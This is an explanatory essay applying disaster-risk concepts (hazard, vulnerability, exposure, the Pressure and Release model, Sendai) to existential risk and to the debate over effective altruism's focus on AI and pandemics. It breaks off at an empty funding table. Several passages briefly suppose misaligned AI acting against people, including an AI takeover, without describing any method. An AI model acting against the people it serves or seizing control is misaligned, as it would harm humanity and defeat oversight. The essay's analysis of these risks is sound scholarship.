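# Hazard, Vulnerability and Exposure: Disaster Risk Reduction Applied to Existential and AI Risk

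## How disaster research turned from hazards to vulnerability

Disaster researchers explain losses by the combination of a hazard such as an earthquake, the people and systems it can reach, and the conditions that make them easy to harm. Some scholars of existential risk, and some critics of how funders choose between AI and other dangers, have borrowed this framing because their field has tended to list possible causes of catastrophe and neglect why a civilisation might fail to withstand them. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, is a major funder of work on such risks. The legal scholars Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas applied the framing to existential risk in 2018, with a typology of existential vulnerability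 and exposure. The framing came out of a dispute within disaster research that began in the 1970s and is still going on.

### The terms

The usual vocabulary comes from the United Nations. *Understanding disaster risk*, a PreventionWeb guide from the UN's disaster office, defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause harm. Exposure is the presence of people, housing, infrastructure and other assets in places a hazard can reach. Vulnerability means the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make those people and assets susceptible to harm. Coping capacity consists of the resources, skills and institutions a society can use to absorb a shock, respond to it and recover. Risk is the potential for loss when hazard, exposure and vulnerability combine, so a volcano on an empty island is a hazard but poses almost no disaster risk. Disaster risk reduction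 is the research and policy field that tries to prevent new disaster risk, reduce existing risk and manage what remains.

PreventionWeb's *Disaster risk* expresses risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability. Suppose a flood of a given height has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year, 100,000 people live within its reach, and it would kill 2 in every 1,000 of them. Expected deaths are then 0.01 × 100,000 × 0.002, or 2 a year. Halving any factor halves the expected deaths, and reducing any factor to zero eliminates them. This is a good reason to consider all three factors, but not to spend equally on them, since halving one may cost a hundred times as much as halving another.

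In practice the factors are not independent. Poor families often live on flood plains because they cannot afford safer land, so their vulnerability leads to their exposure. Authors also define the factors differently. *At Risk* (Wisner, Blaikie and colleagues, 2003), the best-known textbook of the vulnerability school, uses "vulnerable" only for people and calls buildings "unsafe" and economies "fragile", while the UN definition of vulnerability also covers assets and systems. *At Risk* also includes coping capacity in vulnerability, which it defines by people's capacity to anticipate, cope with, resist and recover from a hazard's impact, whereas other schemes score coping capacity separately.

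### Two earthquakes in 2010

On 12 January 2010, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck Haiti, about 25 kilometres from the capital, Port-au-Prince. Six weeks later, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off central Chile and released roughly 500 times as much energy. A little over 500 people died in Chile. Haiti's death toll is uncertain. The Haitian government's figure is 316,000, a household survey by Athena Kolbe and colleagues gave about 158,000, and a report for the US Agency for International Development estimated between 46,000 and 85,000. Even the lowest estimate is nearly ninety times the Chilean toll.

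Buildings accounted for much of the difference. Chile had required earthquake-resistant construction since the 1930s and had tightened its rules after later earthquakes, including the 1960 earthquake, the largest ever recorded. Only a handful of its modern buildings collapsed. Haiti had no building code in force, and builders there commonly set heavy concrete floors and roofs on thin, poorly reinforced columns. Port-au-Prince had not had a comparable earthquake since 1770, so few residents had reason to think about the problem. Haiti also had less coping capacity, because the earthquake destroyed most of its ministries and the headquarters of the UN mission, which would have run the response.

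Differences in hazard and exposure also explain some of the contrast between Haiti and Chile. Magnitude measures energy at the source and is a poor guide to the shaking under a particular house. Haiti's earthquake was shallow and close to a crowded capital, whereas Chile's began offshore, farther from the big cities. Some of Chile's institutions also failed. Officials wrongly told coastal residents that there was no danger of a tsunami, and the waves killed more than 150 people, a large part of the national toll.

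### Hewitt and the "dominant view"

Until the mid-1970s, many researchers treated disasters as accidents of nature, as Faas recounts in *Disaster vulnerability in anthropological perspective* (2016). That assumption could not easily explain why disasters were so much worse in poor countries. In 1976 three geographers, Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner, urged their colleagues to stop regarding such disasters as natural. Kenneth Hewitt made the fullest attack on the older outlook, which he called the "dominant view", in *Interpretations of Calamity* (1983).

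On that view, an extreme natural event causes a disaster, and the suffering that follows is a temporary break in normal life. Scientists should therefore monitor and forecast extreme events, engineers should contain them with dams and sea walls, and emergency services should prepare for any that these defences don't stop. Lavell, in *Ciencias sociales y desastres naturales*, adds that this approach favoured physical science and engineering, and that social scientists were partly to blame for their own absence.

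Hewitt thought the order of explanation was wrong. Droughts, floods and earthquakes recur in known places, and people there live with them as part of ordinary life. Whether a dry year becomes a famine depends on who holds land and stores, who has work, and what the state takes and gives back, all of which is in place before the rain fails. The damage can therefore largely be predicted from ordinary social arrangements. Hewitt argued that by treating disasters as exceptional, experts had confined them to an "archipelago", cut off from the study of the societies in which they happen. The case studies in his volume, which cover the Sahel, Ireland and the Great Plains of the United States among other places, trace losses to economic history as much as to weather.

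The Guatemalan earthquake of 1976 became the standard example of vulnerability. According to Wisner and colleagues, deaths were highest among slum dwellers in Guatemala City and Mayan people in poor towns and hamlets, while the middle class had better-protected houses on safer sites and recovered more easily. A journalist called it a "class-quake". Hewitt's argument is strongest in explaining who dies and who recovers. It is weaker on the size of the event itself, which matters a great deal for some hazards.

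### The Pressure and Release model

Poverty is too general an explanation of how society causes disasters, since most poor people are not in a disaster at any given moment. *At Risk*, which Piers Blaikie, Terry Cannon, Ian Davis and Ben Wisner first published in 1994, offers a more specific mechanism, the Pressure and Release model. The model places people between two pressures, a hazard on one side and a three-link chain of social causes on the other.

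Root causes, which are the most remote from the disaster, are the political and economic systems, and the ideas behind them, that distribute power and resources within a society. Dynamic pressures are the processes through which root causes affect particular places. Wisner and colleagues single out population change, urbanisation, war, global economic pressures such as foreign debt, the degradation of natural resources, global environmental change and adverse agrarian trends. Unsafe conditions are those visible just before a disaster, such as weak houses, dangerous sites and households with no savings. A disaster occurs when a hazard strikes a place with such conditions.

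The 1985 Mexico City earthquake is an example of these steps. The authors trace one root cause to 1521, when the Spanish conquerors chose to build their capital on the bed of a drained lake. Urban growth and, in the years before 1985, inflation were dynamic pressures. The unsafe conditions were buildings that could not withstand strong shaking, on soft ground that amplifies it. In September 1985 an earthquake off the Pacific coast, more than 300 kilometres away, killed thousands of people in the capital. Afterwards many working-class residents refused to move to the outskirts because living near the centre helped them earn a living, and commuting would have taken much of their budget.

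"Release" means reversing the chain, so that a change at any link relieves the pressure on people. Strengthening buildings addresses unsafe conditions, while cheap transport or secure housing addresses the pressures that keep people in them. The model is less helpful for root causes, which can explain a disaster without giving a government anything to act on. Nobody can reverse the founding of Mexico City, for example. The evidence is also weaker for causes further from the event. By the authors' own account, analysis of the links between vulnerability and major global processes was still seriously lacking when they wrote.

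Tracing the longer chain reveals mistakes that a map of hazards would miss. Around the Ecuadorian volcano Tungurahua, which erupted in 1999 and again in 2006, Faas counts roughly 21,000 people in the high-risk zone at the first eruption. The state and a relief organisation built new settlements elsewhere to move people out of the zone, but most of these had no farmland and offered no other work. Resettled farmers went back to their fields below the crater to make a living, which left much of their exposure to the volcano in place. Some were threatened with eviction from their new houses for going back.

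*At Risk* also acknowledges the limits of its approach. In 1986 a cloud of carbon dioxide from Lake Nyos in Cameroon killed 1,700 people in their sleep, rich and poor alike. Wisner and colleagues accept that differences in vulnerability explain almost nothing in that case, but they call such cases rare. They exclude mass extinctions as "beyond the present scale of human systems" and discuss great pandemics such as the Black Death only briefly, partly to show the limits of vulnerability analysis. They also leave out nuclear war and technological hazards, because the book was meant to stop people blaming nature for disasters, and nobody blames nature for these. The standard text therefore sets aside most of the events that worry scholars of existential risk.

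### What states agreed at Sendai

International policy slowly moved in the same direction. *How Hazards Turn Into Disasters* (Bhattacharyya, Aydin and Comes, 2026) compares three successive UN agreements. The Yokohama Strategy of 1994 concentrated on coping capacity and faster recovery. The Hyogo Framework of 2005 added the goals of identifying risk and reducing its underlying causes, but did not specify those causes. The Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction, for 2015 to 2030, treats risk as a combination of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity.

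The framework is voluntary and has four priorities: understanding risk, strengthening the governance of risk, investing in risk reduction, and preparing for response and for rebuilding to a safer standard. Four of its seven targets are to reduce losses, measured by deaths, the number of people affected, economic losses relative to world output, and damage to critical infrastructure and basic services. The other three are to increase the number of countries with national and local strategies, international support for developing countries, and access to early warning. No target measures vulnerability directly, so a state can do well on the loss targets either because it became less vulnerable or because few severe hazards occurred that decade.

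Sendai is much broader in scope than *At Risk*. It applies to disasters of any size, frequency or speed of onset, from natural or man-made hazards, and it explicitly includes environmental, technological and biological hazards. The accompanying UN terminology excludes armed conflict, so the framework covers industrial explosions and epidemics but not wars, even though war is both a dynamic pressure and a root cause in the Pressure and Release model.

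### Deaths, and what lowered them

Evidence suggests that vulnerability affects how many people die in disasters. The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, has high confidence that the severity of impacts from weather and climate events depends strongly on vulnerability and exposure. Wisner and colleagues reproduce Red Cross figures that support the same conclusion. The figures cover 2,557 disasters between 1991 and 2000, grouped by each country's score on the UN's index of income, health and education.

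| Level of human development | Deaths per disaster | Loss per disaster (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,052 | 79 |
| Medium | 145 | 209 |
| High | 23 | 636 |

Deaths per disaster are about 45 times higher in the poorest countries in the table than in the richest, while financial losses are higher in the richest because their property is worth more. But the table does not hold the hazard constant, and it counts deaths per disaster rather than per person exposed, so a drought in a populous country and a windstorm in a small one each count as one disaster.

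Bangladesh is the most persuasive single case. The Bhola cyclone of 1970 killed between 300,000 and 500,000 people in what was then East Pakistan, and a cyclone in 1991 killed around 140,000. Cyclone Sidr killed roughly 3,400 to 4,200 in 2007, although the population had about doubled since 1970. Between 1970 and 2007, the government and the Red Crescent built up a volunteer warning network, and the country added shelters and embankments. In a 2009 study of why so few people died in Sidr, the geographer Bimal Kanti Paul gave much of the credit to warnings and evacuation, but also pointed to luck in where the storm came ashore and how briefly it and its surge lasted.

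Giuseppe Formetta and Luc Feyen compared deaths from climate-related hazards with the number of people exposed across many countries, and reported in 2019 that the average death rate had fallen about 6.5-fold between the 1980s and 2007–2016. Dividing by exposure addresses the main objection to the table above, but the fall could still have explanations other than people becoming safer. A few enormous events account for most disaster deaths, so a decade's average depends heavily on whether one of them falls in it. Databases also now record more small events, which lowers the average even if nobody has become safer. Death counts are uncertain too. Wisner and colleagues note that the toll of the 1994 Northridge earthquake in California ranges from 33 to more than 150, depending on which deaths are attributed to the earthquake.

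The fall in deaths in Bangladesh very probably had causes other than milder weather, but it is much less clear that it supports the vulnerability school's theory. Satellite forecasts, sirens and concrete shelters belong to coping capacity, and the dominant view recommended most of them. Bangladesh was still poor in 2007, and people still farmed the low coast. Deaths fell mainly because of measures that take effect close to the event, while the root causes of vulnerability largely remained.

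### How far the turn went

The disaster scholar David Alexander argued in 2017 that although the vulnerability school had won the argument, hazard-based work still dominated the field more than thirty years after Hewitt and was getting stronger. Several of his ten reasons are political. It is easier to blame nature than human decisions, root causes are complicated and painful to confront, and governments make ideological choices that create vulnerability. A dislike of regulation and the momentum of property development then expose more assets to hazards. Other reasons concern science and money. Funders have invested heavily in the physical sciences for decades, academics rank the social sciences lower, researchers think about magnitude and frequency in physical terms, and people, including those who sell technological fixes, keep their faith in them. The last reason is that vulnerability,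 like friction, can be observed only when something sets it in motion. Researchers must therefore study it hypothetically before a disaster or from the damage afterwards, whereas they can measure a flood in the field.

Alexander's list is an experienced observer's diagnosis and contains no count of papers or budgets. The available figures are suggestive at best. *Multi-hazard risk assessment and management* (Tiggeloven, Raymond and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of people at a 2024 disaster research conference in Amsterdam. The most common specialism was flooding (25 per cent), followed by multi-hazard work (21 per cent), which is unsurprising because the conference was about natural hazards. Even *At Risk* arranges its case chapters by hazard, from famine to volcanoes, because its authors expected readers to be interested in a particular hazard. The later claim that disaster research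 abandoned the hazard-centred approach therefore needs at least these qualifications.

Focusing on hazards is also sometimes justified. An analysis of drought risk on PreventionWeb found that hazard was the main driver in moderate, severe and extreme droughts, although exposure and vulnerability contributed more in countries where risk was rising.

Other critics think the turn was a mistake even by its own standards, or at least risky. The historian Greg Bankoff argued in 2001 that "vulnerability" continues an old Western habit of picturing large parts of the world as diseased, poor and disaster-prone, and so in permanent need of outside intervention. Even Hewitt warned in 1997 that the concept can turn people into passive victims. Wisner and colleagues call Bankoff's history accurate but say it does not help anyone prevent a disaster. They accept more of Hewitt's criticism, agreeing that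 earlier work, including their own, focused too much on people's weaknesses and too little on their capacity to protect themselves. Their response seems right to me only if practice changes too, which is doubtful where agencies still work from checklists of vulnerable groups.

Neil Middleton and Phil O'Keefe also charge that the models in *At Risk* yield only a tautology: poverty and a lack of resources make people vulnerable, so people who are poor and lack resources are vulnerable. *At Risk* replies that a vicious circle is not a tautology, since each disaster leaves its victims more vulnerable to the next. The reply holds as long as analysts can identify vulnerability before the event. If they infer it from the damage, it cannot explain the damage, and Alexander's point about friction shows how easily that can happen.

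Practitioners now use the language of this shift too. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues surveyed 177 emergency professionals in 2024, respondents ranked preparedness, exposure, risk communication, community engagement and disaster financing as the most important factors. They could not have ranked hazards first, however, because the questionnaire's ten factors included hazard severity only as part of exposure.

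Results have not kept up with the change in language. Tiggeloven and colleagues report that early warning and international cooperation have advanced under Sendai, but that the UN's 2023 midterm review found most of the targets unlikely to be met by 2030. The shortfalls are largest for people affected, economic losses and damaged infrastructure. States have also made little progress in preventing new risk, the goal closest to what Hewitt wanted. According to PreventionWeb, average direct disaster losses rose from US$70–80 billion a year in 1970–2000 to US$180–200 billion in 2001–2020, as cities and businesses kept placing more valuable assets in the path of known hazards.

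## Liu, Lauta and Maas's typology of existential vulnerability and exposure

*At Risk* left out mass extinctions and nuclear war, so scholars of existential risk who wanted to use its concepts had to extend them. Liu, Lauta and Maas did so in detail in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, which they presented at a 2016 conference of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and published in the journal *Futures* in April 2018. They accept the usual definition of an existential risk and call what it threatens an existential outcome. They argue that the field had examined too few of the ways such an outcome could come about.

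### The argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An existential hazard, meaning one severe enough to bring about an existential outcome by itself, is sufficient for such an outcome but not necessary.
2. A minor shock can bring down a society that is already vulnerable.
3. Research on existential risk has concentrated on existential hazards and how to stop them.
4. Work on hazards alone may therefore leave the total risk little changed, while persuading people that they are safe.

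The first premise is close to a point of logic, since an existential outcome, by definition, doesn't need a single overwhelming cause. For the second, Liu and colleagues draw on histories of collapsed societies. Jared Diamond described collapse as a slow process with many interacting causes, and Niall Ferguson thinks a complex society can look stable for a long time until a slight disturbance tips it into crisis. Liu and colleagues add that societies are no longer isolated from one another as earlier civilisations were, so the factors that once destroyed one society could now bring down all of them.

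A "boring apocalypse" is an existential outcome that results from ordinary weaknesses and small failures interacting, rather than from a spectacular cause. "Boring" fits the causes better than the pace, because the collapses Ferguson describes are sudden. In one of the paper's examples, AI leads to unemployment, automated cyberattacks and computer-generated propaganda. These would not kill everyone, but they could make the public distrustful, provoke hasty regulation and damage relations between states. Governments would then be worse at handling other dangers, from climate change to synthetic biology.

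The third premise was roughly right in 2018, although Liu, Lauta and Maas cite earlier work on arms races, insurance and research policy. Governance has the same bias. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review commissioned by the UN disaster office and the International Science Council, reports that governments and international bodies mostly deal with extreme risks one hazard at a time, and that the rules on vulnerabilities are even less orderly than those on hazards.

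These premises are not enough to establish the conclusion, because the risk that remains after eliminating direct hazards depends on how much each route contributes. Suppose direct hazards carry an 8 per cent chance of an existential outcome this century and boring apocalypses a further 2 per cent. Eliminating the direct hazards would then remove about four-fifths of the risk, or about a fifth if the figures were reversed. Liu and colleagues suggest that the boring routes "may well" be the bigger problem, but they do not estimate either probability.

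Liu, Lauta and Maas give a separate argument for their worry about false security. A politician who has paid for vaccine factories or technical AI safety research may regard the problem as solved and avoid costlier reforms. This is plausible, but they give no case in which it happened. They want work on vulnerability and exposure alongside work on hazards, and say explicitly that the field is not looking in the wrong places.

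### The formula

Liu and colleagues take their formula from disaster studies, citing *At Risk* among other works:

Existential Risk = Hazard × Vulnerability × Exposure

They define a hazard as an external source of peril and a vulnerability as a weakness within human social, political, economic or legal systems. Exposure is the interface between the two, which is a looser idea than the UN's people and assets within a hazard's reach. Coping capacity has no term of its own, and they count a lack of it as vulnerability. They then produce three variants by attaching the word "existential" to different terms:

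- **Existential Hazard × Vulnerability × Exposure.** The hazard would be enough by itself, as with a physics experiment that made this part of space uninhabitable.
- **Hazard × Existential Vulnerability × Exposure.** An ordinary shock hits a civilisation too fragile to withstand it.
- **Hazard × Vulnerability × Existential Exposure.** An ordinary shock reaches so much of what people depend on that the damage becomes existential.

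Every variant still includes a hazard because even a very fragile system needs a trigger. In the second and third variants, the hazard can be an event that nobody notices or many small events.

Liu, Lauta and Maas say in an endnote that this is not a mathematically valid equation and only expresses how the variables are related. Nobody can measure "existential vulnerability" the way they can measure the factors in a flood calculation, so the formula cannot show that halving it would halve the risk, or that reducing it deserves as much money as reducing the hazard.

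Existential vulnerabilities are also hard to identify in advance, since "existential" refers only to the outcome they would lead to. Disaster researchers face a similar problem when they infer vulnerability from damage, but they can test their indicators against later disasters.

### Four categories

Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities and exposures by how people are responsible for them. Ontological ones come with being human and living on Earth. The other three kinds of vulnerability correspond to legal concepts. Omission is failing to act, negligence is acting without proper care, and intention is acting for a known purpose.

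| Category | Legal counterpart (vulnerability only) | Example of vulnerability | Example of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontological | None | Dependence on food, water and air | Living on a planet with supervolcanoes |
| Passive ("indirect" for exposure) | Omission | No asteroid defence | Extreme climate change |
| Active ("direct" for exposure) | Negligence | Centralised, uniform power grids that a solar flare could disable | Deforestation |
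| Intentional | Intention | Software flaws that spy agencies keep secret for their own use | Biological weapons kept as a deterrent |

Liu, Lauta and Maas divide passive and active vulnerabilities into built, institutional and cultural types. The lack of an asteroid defence is a built vulnerability, as are the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in widely used computer chips. Institutional vulnerabilities come from the top down, such as the lack of an effective global body for managing crises. Cultural ones come from the bottom up, such as a distrust of authorities that undermines the response to a disaster. The authors admit that the difference between passive and active institutional vulnerabilities is small and may come down to recklessness.

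Liu, Lauta and Maas divide exposure differently, into exposure of society and exposure of the natural systems that society needs. They place overfishing under nature because it can limit human development in the long run, even if few people notice it now. Their clearest example of intentional exposure is New Orleans. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the US government gave residents incentives to return and spent billions on rebuilding, although it knew the city would remain unsafe even with better defences. People often accept exposure for the sake of home, work or history, and Liu and colleagues expect governments to make similar choices about much larger dangers.

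### Nuclear forces on launch-on-warning

A state with a launch-on-warning policy is prepared to fire its nuclear missiles when its sensors report an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, which leaves leaders only minutes to decide. These warnings can be false. In November 1979, simulated data from a training exercise got into the main US warning computers, which displayed a full-scale Soviet attack. Officers checked other sensors and found no sign of an attack.

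The hazard in this case is a false alarm, which would not normally be listed among the things that could end civilisation. The vulnerability, which Liu and colleagues class as intentional, is the combination of fallible sensors, centralised authority to launch and a policy of not waiting for confirmation. They also class the weapons themselves as an intentional exposure. More specifically, they include the fact that states keep arsenals large enough to cause a nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks sunlight and crops fail, when a smaller arsenal might deter just as well.

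Everyone who depends on those crops is exposed, in the UN's sense of the word. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a report published by the UN disaster office, cites an estimate that up to 5 billion people could starve. The lack of any prepared alternative food supply is a passive vulnerability.

Separating the terms shows several ways to reduce the risk from nuclear war. Better sensors reduce the hazard, a longer decision time reduces the vulnerability, smaller arsenals reduce the exposure, and emergency food plans add coping capacity. This is clearer than listing nuclear war as a single hazard. But specialists in nuclear weapons had studied false alarms and alert levels for decades without the typology, so in this case it mostly organises existing knowledge.

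The label "intentional" is also debatable. States intend to be able to launch quickly, but they may only tolerate the chance of an accident, which a lawyer would call recklessness. Liu and colleagues answer by citing the economist Kenneth Boulding, who argued in 1986 that weapons with no chance of going off would deter nobody. They also cite 1995 advice to US Strategic Command that it can help if some elements appear "out of control". But Boulding's argument shows only that deterrence needs some chance of a deliberate launch, not a risk of accidents, and the 1995 advice concerned appearances.

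### Where AI and the internet belong

Liu and colleagues list AI as a hazard, a vulnerability and an exposure. They name it, with nanotechnology and synthetic biology, among the technologies that pose existential hazards. They also list misaligned, "apocalyptic" AI as an intentional vulnerability and AI, along with nuclear power, as an indirect exposure.

Much of this is defensible, because one technology can play different parts in different chains of events. An AI system that acts against people is a hazard. If a city relies on AI to run its power grid and the software fails in a storm, that reliance is a vulnerability to the storm. Liu, Lauta and Maas make a similar point about AI surveillance, which could help to catch someone engineering a pandemic, help a totalitarian regime to find its opponents, or reveal nuclear forces that a state had thought were hidden, which would weaken deterrence.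 They accept that a superintelligent system could be enough to cause an existential outcome, but think that much less capable systems could also contribute to one.

The entry for misaligned AI is harder to defend. A misaligned system has goals that its makers did not mean to give it, so it would usually fit better under negligence than intention. Liu and colleagues also don't say what hazard would act on this vulnerability, and their formula needs one to calculate a risk. Their mistake is to sort objects into hazards, vulnerabilities and exposures, when these terms describe the roles that objects play in a scenario. Neither AI nor nuclear weapons have a fixed place in the formula until someone specifies that scenario.

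The same problem arises with shared infrastructure. Liu, Lauta and Maas class the internet and energy markets as exposures because they create new interfaces between hazards and vulnerabilities. But they class uniform power grids, common chip designs and globalised economic institutions as vulnerabilities, though these also connect distant people to the same failure.

The distinction between exposure and vulnerability works only for a specific hazard, so it can't be applied to "the internet" in general. If the hazard is a computer worm, a hospital's internet connection is exposure and its unpatched software is vulnerability, so disconnecting the machines reduces exposure and patching them reduces vulnerability. If the hazard is a solar storm that cuts off the internet, the hospital's inability to work offline is the vulnerability.

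### Limits and objections

Liu and colleagues concede that some hazards are so large that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter. Their examples are a physics experiment that makes this part of space uninhabitable and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity unknowingly lives. No building code or food reserve would help, so the only option is to prevent the hazard. They consider such hazards a small subset. The size of that subset is crucial for anyone deciding where to focus their work, and people disagree about whether it would include an AI takeover.

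They also warn that measures meant to reduce one risk can create others. For example, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet, but interrupting the spraying could do serious harm. They accept that the typology makes the subject more complicated and responses harder to frame, and they leave open whether its benefits outweigh these drawbacks.

A more damaging objection is that the typology doesn't rank vulnerabilities by importance. Greeting customs that spread disease, missing asteroid defences and the end of a simulation we may be living in appear in the same tables, with no probabilities or costs. The typology orders vulnerabilities only by how much law can do about them, which supposedly increases from ontological to intentional ones. This ordering is doubtful, since a state that keeps a vulnerability on purpose has a reason to resist any law against it.

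Liu, Lauta and Maas can reply that a typology is meant to guide further research, and they do call their work early and tentative. They also argue that reducing vulnerability brings benefits in smaller disasters, which makes a precise ranking less urgent. Those replies justify publishing the typology, but they don't establish that boring apocalypses account for much of the total risk.

The missing numbers are also hard to supply. Sundaram and Mani contrast an estimate of about 1 in 6 this century for a civilisation-threatening eruption with the philosopher Toby Ord's 1 in 10,000, and suggest that Ord's figure may be a severe underestimate. Both figures could be right, because the 1 in 6 is the chance of a hazard, a very large eruption, while Ord was estimating a risk, the chance that an eruption causes an existential catastrophe.

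The step from decline to extinction is the weakest part of the argument. The collapses that Diamond and Ferguson describe ended states and ways of life, but not humanity. Liu and colleagues reply that societies are now connected and that a permanent loss of humanity's potential counts as existential even if people survive. Connection makes a worldwide collapse more likely, but it doesn't make one permanent, and they offer little evidence that survivors could never rebuild.

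Other researchers have tried to fill this gap. Sundaram and Mani describe a 2013 scenario by Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel in which a shock destroys food and health systems, the survivors lose their technology and scatter into enclaves, and the last groups die in natural disasters they can no longer withstand. The scenario shows how collapse could lead to extinction, but not how likely each step is. According to *What could go wrong?*, a survey of lists of catastrophes, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes in a 2025 review of expert opinion that extinction would be hard to bring about because some people would survive most disasters. However, he sees cascading failures of power and food supplies as one of the likelier ways it could happen.

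### What later work kept

Shahar Avin and colleagues published a rival scheme, *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, in the same journal a few weeks before Liu and colleagues' paper. They analyze a catastrophe by the critical system it damages, how the damage spreads around the world, and the failure to prevent or limit it. For an asteroid impact, the critical system is food production, the spread is a dust cloud that blocks sunlight, and the failure is the lack of any means to deflect the asteroid.

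Sundaram and Mani write that Avin and colleagues took Liu and colleagues' approach further. The order of publication makes this unlikely, and Liu and colleagues cite Avin and colleagues' paper, call it elegant and leave the comparison for another time. Avin and colleagues' scheme improves on the typology by including the step by which local damage becomes global, which the typology leaves vague. It also starts from scenarios, so researchers can look for systems that fail in many of them. Such systems are at least candidates for priority, and *What could go wrong?* picks out food as the clearest example.

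The most concrete use of "existential vulnerability" is a 2021 study by Lara Mani and colleagues, which looked for "pinch points" where volcanoes are close to clusters of shipping lanes, submarine cables and other systems that the world relies on. At a pinch point, an eruption far smaller than a supervolcano's could cause global disruption. This supports the premise that a moderate hazard can do outsized damage, although global disruption is far less severe than extinction.

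Stauffer and colleagues' 2023 UN report uses the terms hazard, vulnerability and exposure, but still puts hazards first. The team reviewed the literature, held two expert consultations and asked specialists which of the 302 hazards on a UN list could escalate into a global catastrophe. They used 254 responses, excluded hazards with fewer than five answers, and selected the ten with the highest agreement. All 26 respondents who assessed international armed conflict thought it could escalate, whereas those who assessed flash floods split 38 to 39. The other hazards in the top ten include pandemics, nuclear weapons, volcanic gases and, more surprisingly, harmful algal blooms. The method measures agreement among the people who chose to answer about a hazard, not the hazard's probability or severity.

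AI was not among the 302 hazards, but respondents said that it and climate change were missing. Stauffer and colleagues therefore treat AI separately, as a "transformative process" that could magnify hazards, exposures and vulnerabilities in many sectors, for instance by helping someone design a pathogen or speeding up a military crisis. They also call it an existential risk in itself. Like Liu and colleagues, they give AI several roles, but explain the reasons more clearly.

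The rules for the UN list may explain the omission. According to UNDRR and the International Science Council's *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025), the original compilers left out cascading hazards, underlying drivers such as climate change, and complex human activities that they could not reduce to a few distinct hazards. Stauffer and colleagues hoped their findings would inform the next edition. PreventionWeb's *2025 Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs) online reference* (2025) still has no entry for AI among its 50 technological hazards, although malware and phishing each have one.

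The paper has been influential, but largely through one institution. SJ Beard and Tom Hobson, who reprinted it in *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024), call its approach "now widely adopted". Sundaram and Mani, who call it influential, both work at the Cambridge centre where Liu and colleagues first presented the paper. They also co-wrote the 2023 UN report, and Mani led the volcano study.

Later authors have also kept only part of the typology. Sundaram and Mani give the formula as hazard times vulnerability, omitting exposure. They also describe a newer framework that leaves out exposure, from Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues' *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (2025). Its four elements are hazards, vulnerabilities, the amplification that occurs when they interact, and latent risks that become active only in some future state of the world, such as the aftermath of a catastrophe.

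## The argument against working on AI and pandemics as separate hazards

Liu, Lauta and Maas asked for research on vulnerability alongside research on hazards, but did not say anyone was working on the wrong problem. In January 2023 about ten anonymous members of the EA movement went further. Their forum post, *Doing EA Better*, criticised the movement's concentration on AI and engineered pandemics, partly because EA had ignored disaster research. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp had made much of the same case in *Democratising Risk*, which they circulated in 2021 and republished in a 2024 anthology.

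The contributors to the post did not dismiss the danger from AI. Several of them worked on it, and they questioned only why it received so much emphasis. Their argument about method has four premises:

1. EA takes a hazard-by-hazard approach to existential risk, which means listing possible causes of catastrophe, estimating the probability of each and working on each separately.
2. Disaster researchers abandoned that approach decades ago.
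3. Reducing vulnerability and exposure is usually more effective than reducing hazards, and also protects against hazards that nobody has foreseen.
4. Under deep uncertainty, a robust spread of work is better than an allocation optimised for one set of estimates.

They conclude that even people who agree with EA's current priorities should support a wider spread of work.

### Vulnerability in EA's own writing

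Researchers close to EA had written about vulnerability well before 2023. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), the movement's best-known book on existential risk, estimates a probability for each hazard, including 1 in 10 this century for misaligned AI and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. But it also discusses "risk factors", conditions that raise existential risk without directly causing a catastrophe. Ord measures a risk factor by how far total existential risk would fall if the factor were at its lowest possible level. By this measure, he thinks great-power war contributes at least one percentage point this century, more than most of the hazards on his list.

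Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" (2019) concerns weaknesses in institutions. Bostrom supposes that continued invention will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, for instance if anyone could build a nuclear bomb from common materials. The danger would come from both the invention and what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from using the invention, no global authority can make states cooperate, and at least a few people want to cause destruction.

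In 2020 Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg divided protection against extinction into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive if it does. Extinction happens only if all three fail. Suppose each layer fails one time in ten when the layers before it have failed. The risk is then 1 in 1,000, and halving any one failure rate halves the risk. Like hazard × exposure × vulnerability, this calculation multiplies three factors and leaves out the resources each halving would require.

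*Doing EA Better* acknowledges risk factors but objects that EA lumps them into a single category and treats them as secondary. Cremer and Kemp argue that the line between direct risks and risk factors depends on speculation. In their view, AI counts as a direct risk because people can describe how it could kill everyone, although experts disagree about the steps. They would rather ask how much any process adds to the overall chance of extinction, given the present state of the world.

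Nathaniel Cooke illustrates the problem in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk Frameworks Beyond Forecasting* (2024) with a scenario in which climate change, inequality and AI-powered misinformation drive a group of terrorists to release engineered pathogens at airports around the world. Humanity dies out, largely because governments respond too slowly. Cooke asks whether that would be "extinction from synthetic biology". The label leaves out most of the causes, but they don't necessarily all deserve equal attention. If the group could have found another motive but not another weapon, the pathogens would still be the best place to intervene.

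### How the main funder divides its money

EA's spending fits the contributors' description better than its writing does. In 2023 they named Open Philanthropy as by far the most powerful funder in EA. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it directed over $1 billion that year to all its causes, which include global health and farm animal welfare. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives these figures for the two hazards:

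| Area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
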